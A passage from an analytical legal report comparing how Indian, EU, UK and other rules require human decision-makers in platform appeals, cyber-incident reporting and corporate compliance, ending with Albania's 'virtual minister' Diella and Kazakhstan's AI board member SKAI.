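Yet the portal stores every decision and shows it to the parties when they log in. Publishing the decisions would mostly require removing personal details, which software can largely do. The interviews also conflict on whether platforms comply with the orders. SFLC.in lists "active compliance" by platforms among the committees' achievements, but one of its interviewees said that platforms do not honour the orders.

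### Telephone and broadband customers

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) set up a different system in its 2012 complaint regulations, which it has since amended. A customer first contacts the operator's complaint centre, which registers the complaint under a docket number. The operator's deadline depends on the subject of the complaint and is up to six weeks for billing disputes.

If the answer is unsatisfactory or late, the customer has 30 days to appeal to an appellate authority, which the operator appoints. A two-member advisory committee, with one member from the company and one from a consumer organisation registered with TRAI, considers the appeal first. The appellate authority then decides within 39 days of the appeal and charges no fee.

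The consumer member is the only outsider in this process and can only advise. The appellate authority works for the company, so its independence from the first decision depends on how the company organises it. But the operator's own records can settle many telecom disputes, such as whether a customer ordered a ringtone. A carefully built program with access to those records might decide these disputes better than a hurried manager.

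The regulations do not address automation, but they are written on the assumption that people take part in appeals, since a consumer organisation can only nominate a person to the advisory committee. A program could prepare the file and recommend a result, but an operator that let the program issue the final decision would have trouble showing that its appellate authority had considered the committee's advice.

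TRAI does not decide individual complaints. In 2017 it recommended an independent ombudsman above the companies' appellate authorities, but the government did not create one. Customers can also go to the consumer courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 in a case against Vodafone Idea.

The Telecommunications Act, 2023 left TRAI's regulations in place, so the appellate authority inside the company remains the main route for appeals. Section 28 of the Act requires operators to provide an online mechanism for complaints. Section 30 allows the central government to set up an online system for resolving disputes between users and operators. Operators would have to take part, and the section preserves the right to go to a consumer court. Both sections have been in force since June 2024, but the dispute system does not appear to be running yet.

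### The two European stages

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement earlier, when the platform itself handles a complaint. Under article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge about a removal, a suspension or a refusal to act on a report. The platform must give reasons for its decision and tell the user what other forms of redress are available.

Article 20(6) requires supervision by qualified staff and, separately, decisions that are "not solely" automated. A company might meet the supervision requirement by having a trained team check samples and error rates, much as India's rules arguably allow. "Not solely" applies to the decisions themselves, so the better reading is that a person must contribute something to each one. The article sets no minimum for that contribution, and an employee who confirms a program's recommendation every few seconds might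 technically comply.

Article 21 adds outside dispute bodies, which national regulators certify for independence and expertise. Users can choose among them and pay little or nothing, while the platform pays the costs if it loses. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to take part in good faith.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its first report, for November 2024 to August 2025, showed that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on (MLex, *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds*, 2025). Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026) reports that it found the platforms wrong in more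 than 1,700 cases in the year to March 2026.

Like the Indian 47%, these figures cover only people determined enough to appeal twice. A reversal rate can also rise when a platform fails to send the disputed content and the body rules for the user by default. Even so, platforms should already have given these cases the human attention that article 20(6) requires, and a reversal rate this high gives little reason to think they did so carefully.

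Enforcement has concentrated on the forms that users fill in. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding, as announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to add a text box in which users can explain an appeal and to let them attach up to three files, so users will at least be able to give the reviewer new information.

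It is not clear who the reviewer will be. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, who wants Meta to explain who will examine the files and how much of that work software will do. Her group documented more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Ströbele Romero writes that Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate posts. The Commission said that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant. No regulator seems to have penalised a platform under article 20(6) so far.

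The four routes compare as follows.

| Route | Who decides | Time allowed for a decision | Does it bind the company? | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance Appellate Committee | Three government appointees | 30 days, as a target | Yes | Yes |
| Telecom appellate authority | The operator's appointee, after advice from two people | 39 days | Yes | Assumed, not stated |
| Article 20 complaint | The platform | No fixed limit | Yes, as its own decision | A person must take part |
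| Article 21 dispute body | A certified independent body | 90 days, or 180 if very complex | No | Assumed, not stated |

### One closed account, in Delhi and in Lyon

Suppose Meera sells saris through Instagram from a shop in Delhi. Software links her account to a fraudster who once used the same phone, and closes her account overnight. She complains to the grievance officer and receives a paragraph saying her account broke the community standards.

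Indian law does not require a person to make the decision to close the account. Whether Instagram had to warn her first is debatable. The notice duty in rule 4(8) may not cover whole accounts, since MeitY treats ending a user's access and removing content as separate measures elsewhere in the rules. But the government told a court in 2022 that a large platform should give the user reasons and a chance to respond when it suspends an account on its own initiative, according to Scroll.in's *Social media users can act against platform for suspending account without notice*.

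Meera can also challenge the template reply under the platform's duty to give reasons. But if the grievance officer only has to supervise the system, her complaint may pass through this stage without any human reading it. The members of the appellate committee would then be the first people required to consider it. If they are late, she can ask the High Court to hurry them. If they rule against her, she can challenge their decision there or sue Meta in a civil court.

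Suppose the same thing happens to Claire, who sells scarves in Lyon. Instagram may still close her account automatically, but it must give her reasons and tell her if it used automated means. If she complains, a qualified member of staff must take part in deciding the complaint. A refusal that software alone wrote and sent would breach article 20(6), though Claire could not tell this from the message. She can then take the dispute to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe, or to a court.

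Claire is therefore entitled to a human reviewer one stage earlier than Meera, but that reviewer works for the company that closed Claire's account. Meera's reviewer can give Meta a binding order, which Claire's independent reviewer can't do.

Either reviewer may lack the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe says that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content it needs for an independent review. Without that content, a reviewer can judge whether the platform's stated reason makes sense, but not whether it is true. A civil court has more power to obtain evidence. *Delhi High Court Directs Meta To Disclose Material* (Prasad, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the court ordered Meta to produce the material it had relied on to disable a stock market adviser's Instagram account. But a lawsuit may cost a small shop more than its account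 is worth.

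## Contacts for cyber security incidents

A company must report a cyber attack to CERT-In without being asked, normally within six hours, whereas grievance officers respond to users' complaints and platforms' police contacts respond to orders. The company must also have already given CERT-In the name and mobile number of a contact person. That person's legal duties are very light, and software can do most of the related work. Telecom companies must also appoint a much more senior officer.

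### What CERT-In requires

The duties come from CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), dated 28 April. They cover service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government organisations, so hospitals and steel mills must comply as well as social networks. Most organisations had sixty days to prepare, but CERT-In (2022) gave small and medium-sized businesses until 25 September that year.

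The six hours start when an organisation notices an incident or someone tells it about one. An annexure lists twenty types of incident, including ransomware, data leaks, fake mobile apps and hijacked social media accounts. Organisations can report by email, phone or fax.

CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, published that May, relaxed the reporting deadline. The six-hour limit applies to the more serious or widespread incidents on the list, such as data breaches and attacks that endanger people's safety. The first report can be incomplete, as long as the rest follows within a reasonable time.

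Organisations must also keep the logs of their computer systems, which are automatic records of what the systems did and when, for a rolling 180 days. The directions require the logs to stay within Indian jurisdiction, but the FAQ allows storage abroad if the organisation can produce them in a reasonable time.

CERT-In can order an organisation to take action or supply information, in a format "up to and including near real-time". Nobody can type a report in near real time, so the drafters must have had a direct feed from the organisation's computers in mind. The FAQ says that CERT-In will ask for information case by case and does not plan a standing arrangement.

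The six-hour and 180-day limits are still current. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reports that CERT-In repeated both in November, in its new guidelines on AI security audits.

### A name and a mobile number

Every organisation must designate a "Point of Contact" and send CERT-In the contact's details on the form in Annexure II. The form has eight fields: name, designation, organisation name, office address, email ID, mobile number, office phone and office fax. These fields are clearly meant for a person, because "designation" means a job title in Indian office usage and software doesn't need a mobile phone, though a company could perhaps enter a team's name in the first field.

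CERT-In's directions assign no decisions to the contact person. The organisation must designate the contact and keep the details up to date, and CERT-In must send all its requests and directions to that contact. The organisation remains responsible for complying with them. A company could therefore name a junior employee who forwards every message to colleagues.

Neither the directions nor the FAQ requires the contact to be an employee or to live in India, so an engineer in Singapore or an outside consultant could hold the post. The FAQ says that anyone offering services to users in India must designate a contact, even a provider with no physical presence there. Khaitan & Co (2022) read it the same way. Conventus Law describes the requirement as a point of contact "in India", but that condition appears in neither the directions nor the FAQ.

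The FAQ says that an organisation cannot transfer its duty to report to a consultant. It also says that a request for logs must come from a CERT-In officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank, one grade below a Director. However, the FAQ states that it is not a legal document and may change.

### The penalty for ignoring CERT-In

Under section 70B(7) of the Information Technology Act, anyone who fails to give CERT-In information or obey its directions faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (ten million rupees), or both. The maximum fine was ₹1 lakh until 30 November 2023, when it rose a hundredfold. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) gives the old and new wording. The law that raised the fine also replaced prison terms with financial penalties in several other sections of the Act, but kept the prison term in this one.

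Parliament passed another law of this kind in 2026, but the 79 Acts listed in TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* do not include the Information Technology Act, so the 2023 wording stands. The 2023 law also raises minimum fines by 10% every three years, but this does not affect section 70B(7), which sets no minimum fine.

Prosecutions should be rare because a court can take up the offence only on a complaint from an authorised CERT-In officer, and CERT-In promises in the FAQ to use this power reasonably and when the failure is deliberate.

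Even so, the penalty looks out of proportion to the duty to name a contact. Rules from 2013 already required companies to name one, with a penalty of at most ₹25,000 for failing to do so. When CERT-In repeated the duty in its directions, the same failure became a crime. Nishith Desai Associates' *CERT-In Direction needs revisiting* (2022) argues that the agency had no power to do this, because section 70B(6) lets it direct particular organisations but not make general rules. The section allows directions to "service providers, intermediaries, data centres, body corporate and any other person", which could support either reading. The gap between the penalties has since grown. Breaking the 2013 rules now carries a penalty of up to ₹1 lakh, plus compensation to anyone harmed, while the maximum fine for breaking the directions is ₹1 crore.

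### One night at an online pharmacy

Suppose an online pharmacy in Pune has named Farhan, its head of IT, as its contact for cyber security incidents. At 1:40 on a Sunday morning, its monitoring software detects customer records being sent from a database to an unfamiliar address. Within a minute, the software has disconnected the server and copied the logs. By 1:50, a language model has filled in most of the incident report, including the times, the systems affected and the address that received the data.

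CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) encourages this kind of automation. It recommends that software sort alerts by urgency, and its examples of automation include isolating a machine. It also recommends "human approval for critical actions", which presumably include taking the whole shop offline. But the blueprint is advice, so the pharmacy breaks no rule if it lets the software act alone.

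Nobody at the pharmacy has seen the alert yet, so it is not obvious whether the six hours for reporting the incident to CERT-In have begun. The cautious course is to count from the alert, which makes the deadline 7:40. CERT-In's definition of an incident includes a "suspected" one, and a company that installed software to detect attacks will have trouble arguing that it hadn't noticed one. The pharmacy could still argue that a company notices an incident only when an employee does, because security software raises many false alarms.

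At 2:30 the engineer on call rules out the possibility that a colleague had set up a new backup without telling anyone. She classifies the event as a data breach, which brings it under the six-hour limit. Software could have proposed the same classification, and would often be right, but it can't check something that only a colleague knows.

At 4:00 Farhan and the company's lawyer review the draft, which says that attackers stole 80,000 prescriptions. They know from the logs that data left the server, but not yet how much of it was prescriptions, so the lawyer changes "stole" to "may have stolen". A customer could later quote that sentence in court. Farhan emails the report at 5:30.

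According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026), CERT-In gives each report a tracking number, analyses it, advises on how to contain the attack and expects updates as the organisation learns more. At 10:00 an officer asks Farhan for the login records by noon, and whether the pharmacy will close its payment page until it is sure the attackers have gone. Software can fetch the records, but closing the page would cost a day's sales, so Farhan rings the managing director.

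The law requires the organisation to report, keep its logs and do what CERT-In directs, but lets it choose how, so no step has to be done by a person. The only requirement that seems to call for a person is the one to name a contact, which the pharmacy met by putting Farhan's name on the form. If the pharmacy had let the software send its draft at 1:50, it would have met the deadline with nearly six hours to spare and could have corrected the figure later. In practice, people classify the event, settle the wording and answer the questions because a mistake could be expensive.

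### The telecom company's security officer

A telecom company in the same position would also have to answer to the Department of Telecommunications. The Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Rules, 2024, in force since November 2024, require every telecommunication entity to appoint a Chief Telecommunication Security Officer. The officer must be an Indian citizen, live in India and be responsible to the board of directors or a similar governing body. The officer's duties include coordinating with the government on how the company carries out the rules and reports incidents.

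The company must report a security incident to the government within six hours of becoming aware of it, with a description and details of the affected system. Within 24 hours it must add the number of users affected, how long the incident lasted, the area it covered, how far it disrupted the service, and the remedial measures taken or proposed. CERT-In's directions also apply to telecom companies, so one attack can require two reports within six hours.

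The security officer is a contact but, unlike CERT-In's point of contact, must also meet citizenship and residence conditions and answer to the directors for the company's security. The citizenship condition is strict even by Indian standards, since a large platform's chief compliance officer only has to live in the country. Answering to the board gives the officer a route to the people who can approve spending or shut down part of the network, and makes it harder for the directors to claim later that nobody told them of the danger.

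The rules don't require the officer to write the reports. Software can detect the attack, count the affected users and draft both reports. The list of proposed measures in the 24-hour report is the hardest part to automate, because a proposal to replace equipment or cut off a supplier commits the company to doing it. Someone with the authority to make that commitment has to approve the proposal.

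The government amended these rules in October 2025, mainly to cover banks, apps and other businesses that identify their customers by phone number. The Department of Telecommunications notified the amendment on 22 October, republished it by mistake a week later and rescinded the republication on 25 November, so the original amendment remains in force. It appears not to change the security officer's post or require the newly covered businesses to create one.

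### A data feed or a telephone number

One could argue that a machine-readable channel, through which companies' systems send incident data straight to CERT-In's, would serve the agency better than a list of names. Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026) gives official figures of about 1.15 million incidents in 2023 and more than 2.4 million in 2025, or roughly 6,600 a day. Not all of these are company reports, and CERT-In may have found many itself, but no agency could carefully read that many emails and faxes. According to the FAQ, incidents are tracked to find the links between them, which software does far better with data in a standard format.

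A shared format would also reduce duplication. Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, requires non-bank payment operators to report incidents to it within six hours in its own format. A payment company under attack may therefore have to describe the same event to two agencies. Its named contact can also be unavailable or have changed jobs.

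Since 2016 the United States has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that lets companies and agencies exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses hackers use, without anyone typing them in. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal contributor had stopped sending them. A compulsory Indian channel might do better, since companies joined the American system voluntarily and it carried only indicators, not full incident reports. Still, the case shows that a working connection doesn't guarantee that anyone will send useful data through it.

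The main argument for keeping a human contact is that in a crisis an agency needs someone who can commit the company. CERT-In may want a service shut down within the hour, and a data feed has no authority to agree to that. A company could authorise its software to obey such requests automatically, but then an attacker could shut the service down by forging a message from CERT-In, whereas a person could ring CERT-In back to check. The risk is realistic, because forged court orders have already been used to block 129 betting sites.

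This is a good argument for the telecom rules, which require an officer with direct access to the board. Farhan was useful at 10:00 only because he could reach the managing director by phone. The argument is weaker for CERT-In's point of contact, who may have no authority to commit the company to anything.

The two methods also work well together. Since January 2025, banks and other financial firms in the European Union have reported major incidents on a standard form with fixed data fields, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The form still asks for the name, email address and phone number of a first and second contact person. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026) similarly advises technology suppliers to notify CERT-In automatically of security flaws and their patches, and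 to designate liaison officers and "escalation contacts" for incidents. For everyone else, CERT-In could easily improve matters by adding two lines to Annexure II, one for a deputy and one for whoever can authorise a shutdown.

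## Officers who are personally liable

CERT-In's point of contact has few duties that could lead to a court appearance, but a large platform's chief compliance officer can be personally liable in a case about a user's post. Software can do much of the compliance officer's work, but a court can't punish software.

### What the officer is liable for

Rule 4(1)(a), reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 4(1) in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2021), requires a large platform to appoint one of its "key managerial personnel" or another senior employee. The appointee must live in India. "Key managerial personnel" is a company law term that includes the chief executive, the finance chief, the company secretary and full-time directors. The rule does not define "senior employee", so a platform could probably appoint an experienced lawyer or policy manager.

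The officer can be liable only if someone brings proceedings about content that the platform hosts and the officer failed to ensure that the platform observed due diligence. If a platform removes a defamatory video on time after a valid notice, the officer should avoid liability, however much harm the video did. But the officer may become a defendant alongside the company if the platform misses the notice because nobody was checking the inbox.

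The rule itself sets no penalty. Depending on the law the case is brought under, an officer could have to pay damages in a civil suit or go to prison in a criminal one. It is also unclear whether an officer who did everything possible has still "failed to ensure" compliance if the platform broke the rules anyway. Section 85 of the Information Technology Act, which covers offences by companies, offers a defence to people who prove that they did not know of the offence or took all due care to prevent it, but that defence would not apply in an ordinary civil suit for defamation.

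An officer could also argue that a ministry can't create personal liability through rules when section 79 mentions only the intermediary. The rule guarantees a hearing before liability, but its wording gives that right to the platform, so the officer would have to rely on the usual protections of a trial.

Under Rule 7, a platform that fails to observe the IT Rules loses its safe harbour, whether or not any individual was at fault. A platform with no compliance officer therefore risks its safe harbour even though there is no officer to punish. If head office overrules a careful officer, the company may lose its safe harbour while the officer has a good defence.

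MeitY's draft amendment of March 2026 would give the officer more to ensure by making the ministry's advisories binding.

### Twitter's vacant posts

Large platforms had until late May 2021 to fill the new posts. Google, Facebook, WhatsApp and the Indian network Koo had reportedly appointed compliance officers, according to an opinion piece in ThePrint, while Twitter asked for more time. Twitter said it was particularly worried about a rule that could make an individual criminally liable for content on its service.

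A lawyer, Amit Acharya, asked the Delhi High Court to make Twitter comply with the IT Rules. In early July the government told the court that Twitter still had no proper compliance officer, grievance officer or nodal contact person, and had therefore lost its immunity under section 79. Twitter appointed an interim compliance officer on 6 July. Jain (2021), in *Govt Can Act Against Twitter Over Non-Compliance Of IT Rules*, reports that on 8 July Justice Rekha Palli said Twitter was technically in contempt of court for not making clear that the appointment was interim. She refused to protect the company in the meantime and said the government could act against it under the law.

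Twitter stated in its next affidavits that the "contingent worker" in the grievance post was also the compliance officer, Entrackr reports. At the hearing on 28 July, the judge pointed out that the rules required a key manager or a senior employee as compliance officer, according to Rediff's *Delhi HC unhappy with Twitter for not complying with IT Rules* (2021). Twitter still had no nodal contact person. The judge gave it a final week to file a better affidavit, LiveLaw reports. "I am giving you a long rope," she said, but warned that the court would not do so forever (Bar and Bench's *Affidavits show "total non-compliance" with IT Rules 2021*).

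In early August Twitter told the court that it had appointed permanent employees to all three posts. On 10 August the government accepted that the company was complying.

The judge had a practical reason to object to the employment arrangement. A temporary worker on another firm's payroll is unlikely to have the authority to tell Twitter's engineers or lawyers what to do, and may be gone by the time a case reaches trial.

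The dispute left open whether Twitter had lost safe harbour during those ten weeks. Safe harbour is a defence that a platform raises when someone sues or prosecutes it, so a ministry can't remove it by announcement. A court would have to decide the point in a case about particular content, and none seems to have done so.

### The case for having someone to punish

A court can question, disqualify or imprison a person, but it can do little to a company except fine it or restrict its business. Shareholders pay the fine, and a profitable company may treat it as a running cost. By the time the company is fined, a manager who cut the content moderation team to save money may have collected a bonus and left.

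A named officer who might go to prison has a reason to act earlier. The officer will want to know whether notices are going unanswered, and will object in writing when a colleague proposes cutting the budget of the team that answers them. Software cannot be punished in a comparable way, because a company could delete a program that broke the law and install another copy the next day.

Personal liability in Indian law extends well beyond internet regulation. Most Indian laws hold certain individuals liable for a company's breaches, according to Rajan and Joshi's *Individual liability and the role of compliance officers*. The Companies Act, 2013, for example, punishes an "officer who is in default", a term that can include a compliance officer.

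Personal liability may also encourage the officer to have too much content removed. In principle, failing to tell a user about a removal breaches due diligence just as leaving an unlawful post online does. But a post that someone says caused a riot is much more likely to lead to a criminal case than the removal of a harmless joke. An officer worried about prison will therefore tend to favour removal, particularly with only three hours to decide.

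### Pressure on local staff

Critics object that a resident officer gives the government someone to threaten when it wants a foreign company to give in. Even a company with a good legal argument against an order will find it harder to press if an employee in Delhi could be arrested first.

In June 2021 police in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, summoned the head of Twitter's Indian subsidiary because users had shared a video of an assault. He replied that he had no control over content. In July the Karnataka High Court found that the police had used the summons to harass him, and allowed them to question him only by video or at his home or office. Two years later Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey said that Indian officials had threatened to raid employees' homes.

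The government rejects the charge. In May 2021 it responded to Twitter's complaints by assuring social media companies that their staff would always be safe in India. A minister called Dorsey's account a lie and said that nobody at Twitter had gone to jail. The government also argues that a company with millions of Indian users must obey Indian law, and that users and courts need someone in the country who can answer for the company.

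Both sides have a point. The executive in Ghaziabad was not the compliance officer, so abolishing that post would not stop the police from pressing whichever employee they could find. But the rule gives the police a named person to pursue and a legal theory for doing so. The Karnataka ruling is some comfort, though it came more than a month after the summons, and a company under threat may give in sooner.

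A company that removes its local staff to avoid this liability can have its service blocked. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, saying that a judge had threatened its representative with arrest. Brazil's Supreme Court then blocked the service because X had no representative in the country, and lifted the block in October after X appointed one and paid its fines.

### India's data protection officer

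India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 creates a post with a similar name but much less personal risk. The government can designate an organisation a "significant data fiduciary" on grounds such as the amount or sensitivity of the personal data it handles. The organisation must then appoint a data protection officer who is based in India, represents it under the Act and is the point of contact for complaints. The officer must be "an individual" responsible to the board of directors or a similar body.

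Under those two words, neither a program nor an outside firm can hold the post. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, lets a company contract the role out, and regulators accept an organisation as the contractor. The Indian Act reserves no particular task for the officer, so software could sort the complaints and draft the answers.

The Act allows fines of up to ₹150 crore (1.5 billion rupees) on an organisation that neglects the duties of a significant data fiduciary, but makes no special provision for punishing the officer. These duties are due to apply from May 2027, eighteen months after the commencement notification of November 2025, unless the government changes the date.

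### Britain's senior managers

The British regime for financial firms puts more pressure on individuals than either Indian post, but defines their duties more carefully. It began with banks in 2016, after public anger that so few senior bankers had been held accountable for the 2008 crisis, and now covers most financial firms. The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), approve people for the most senior posts, and each of those people has a written statement of their responsibilities.

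According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators can act against a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach or stop it continuing. The regulator must prove that failure. Parliament had planned to make managers prove their innocence but dropped the idea before the regime applied to them. Under section 85 of the Indian Act, the accused must prove due care.

| | Chief compliance officer, India | Data protection officer, India | Senior manager, UK |
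|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the post | Senior employee living in India | An individual based in India | A person the regulators approve |
| Line to the board | Not required | Required | Usually on the board or just below it |
| Personal liability | For failing to ensure due diligence | None specific to the post | For failing to take reasonable steps |
| Possible penalty | Depends on the law behind the case | None specific to the post | Fine, suspension or ban |

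A separate British offence carries up to seven years in prison, but only for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

In 2026 the debate has been about what these managers must show when their firm uses AI built by someone else. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI (quoted by HFW). According to Regulation Tomorrow, the committee wanted guidance by the end of the year on the assurance expected from senior managers. The software vendor Aveni reports that the FCA's David Geale had told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI.

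That left managers asking, as HCR Law put it, whether it is enough to understand a tool's general purpose and features or whether they must also understand its more complex workings. Few people at a bank could explain why a large neural network refused a particular loan. If the law required managers to do so, few could safely take responsibility for such a network.

The FCA has kept the regime and tried to explain it better. In April it confirmed changes that, according to Katten, are meant to reduce unnecessary burdens while preserving individual accountability. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA's own review of AI in retail finance also left the regime unchanged. On 19 October the FCA issued guidance with examples of good and poor practice, one part of which covers governance and accountability (LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026)). Wraight (2026), in *Data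 Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA had found weak oversight and unclear accountability at firms.

In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained in November that the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Six days later the FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the central message was that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

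An older case gives a better idea of what "reasonable steps" might involve. In 2018 TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company ran, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. It did not expect him to have found the faults in the software himself.

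If regulators treat AI the same way, a manager will need to show who tested a model and on which customers, how the firm would notice if it began to fail, and who could switch it off. The manager will not need to explain how the model works internally. Software can produce most of the required evidence, but someone has to ask for it and be willing to delay a launch when it is missing.

### Blame without control

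Naming a person as liable does not settle whether that person deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that in some of these cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, so society must either give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap.

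In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the confused pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves.

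India's chief compliance officer fits Elish's description uncomfortably well. The officer must ensure that the whole platform complies, but the rule does not give the officer a budget, access to error rates, a veto over product changes or protection from dismissal. The Indian subsidiary of a foreign platform often sells advertising, while a company in the United States or Ireland runs the service. An officer in Mumbai may have to ask colleagues in California to change the software, without the power to make them do it.

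Suppose head office cuts the team that checks posts in Tamil, over the officer's written objection. The platform's software then misreads a valid government notice, so a video stays online and a crowd attacks a shop. The executives who cut the team are abroad, so prosecutors charge the officer. The officer would then be a moral crumple zone, unless the court accepts the written objection as proof of due care. If the officer had never asked how the platform handled Tamil notices, the charge would look much more like ordinary negligence.

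Matthias's responsibility gap matters less here because most of the due diligence consists of procedures. Nobody at Meta could have predicted each of the millions of restrictions it imposed in India in the first half of 2026, but an officer can find out whether the company reviewed its detection tools, published its monthly report and answered notices on time. If a well-tested program still makes a harmful mistake that no reasonable check would have caught, the officer has probably not failed at anything, and it seems right that no individual should be punished.

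No Indian court appears to have convicted a chief compliance officer under this rule in any reported case, so all of this remains untested. MeitY could reduce the risk of misplaced blame by borrowing from the telecom security rules and making the officer answerable to the board of the company that actually runs the platform. The officer could then at least raise objections with the people able to act on them.

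### Albania's virtual minister

Two governments have tried appointing software to an office. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement and keep it free of corruption.

Prime Minister Edi Rama was legally responsible for Albania's virtual minister from the start. DW reports that a presidential decree made him responsible for its "establishment and functioning", and that the country's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

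Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. According to the court's announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

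The opposition lost because the court found that it had no jurisdiction. The disputed wording affected only the prime minister and set no general rule that the court could review. The members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between state bodies. The court also could not examine whether Diella was eligible for office, because there was no actual office-holder.

The court's full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program for processing data in public tenders, with no legal capacity or rights. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

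The decrees stand, but the court never decided whether they are constitutional. It did make clear that Diella is not legally a minister, so human officials still hold the power to award contracts and bear the blame for corrupt ones. The government can keep the title for publicity, but citizens who read that a minister oversees tenders may look in the wrong place for the person responsible. Diella's makers have also faced legal trouble. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that an actor, Anila Bisha, sued over the use of her face and voice, and Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* describes corruption investigations involving people who created the program.

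### Kazakhstan's digital director

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further and gave a program a vote on its board. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as an independent member that had analysed board decisions since 2008. SKAI took part in six of seven board meetings by the end of that year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

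Kazakh company law seems to bar an AI from serving as a board member. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes the law on joint stock companies, under which a board member "may only be a natural person". The Samruk-Kazyna fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov answers that the special law covers who elects the directors but does not change who is eligible. This looks right, since otherwise the shareholder could ignore every other qualification too.

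The same company law forbids directors to delegate their functions. This complicates SKAI's role, because the fund held 16 of its 21 board meetings in 2025 by absentee voting. Ospanov asks whether a person would have to sign SKAI's ballot, and whether that would count as delegation.

A successful challenge seems unlikely in practice. Only a shareholder, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can bring one, and the only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. If all eight members vote, removing SKAI's vote could change the result only when the board had split four to four. But a court might also object to the board's composition, and the board decides on large borrowings and asset sales. Ospanov therefore advises investors to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision.

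The fund's 2026 listings still show SKAI on the board. KASE's May notice, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), lists "eight people", a count that includes the software. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report, however, lists four independent directors, all human. No court appears to have ruled on the appointment. SKAI has no legal capacity, so legal responsibility for the board's decisions falls on the seven human directors, including the prime minister, who chairs it.

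The result would probably be the same in most large economies. India's Companies Act requires a board to consist of individuals, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person. A company that only wants a program's advice can get it without making the program a director. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a board seat for an AI "observer" called Aiden Insight, which follows the board's discussions and offers analysis while the human directors make the decisions.

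## When a computer's output counts as an official's decision

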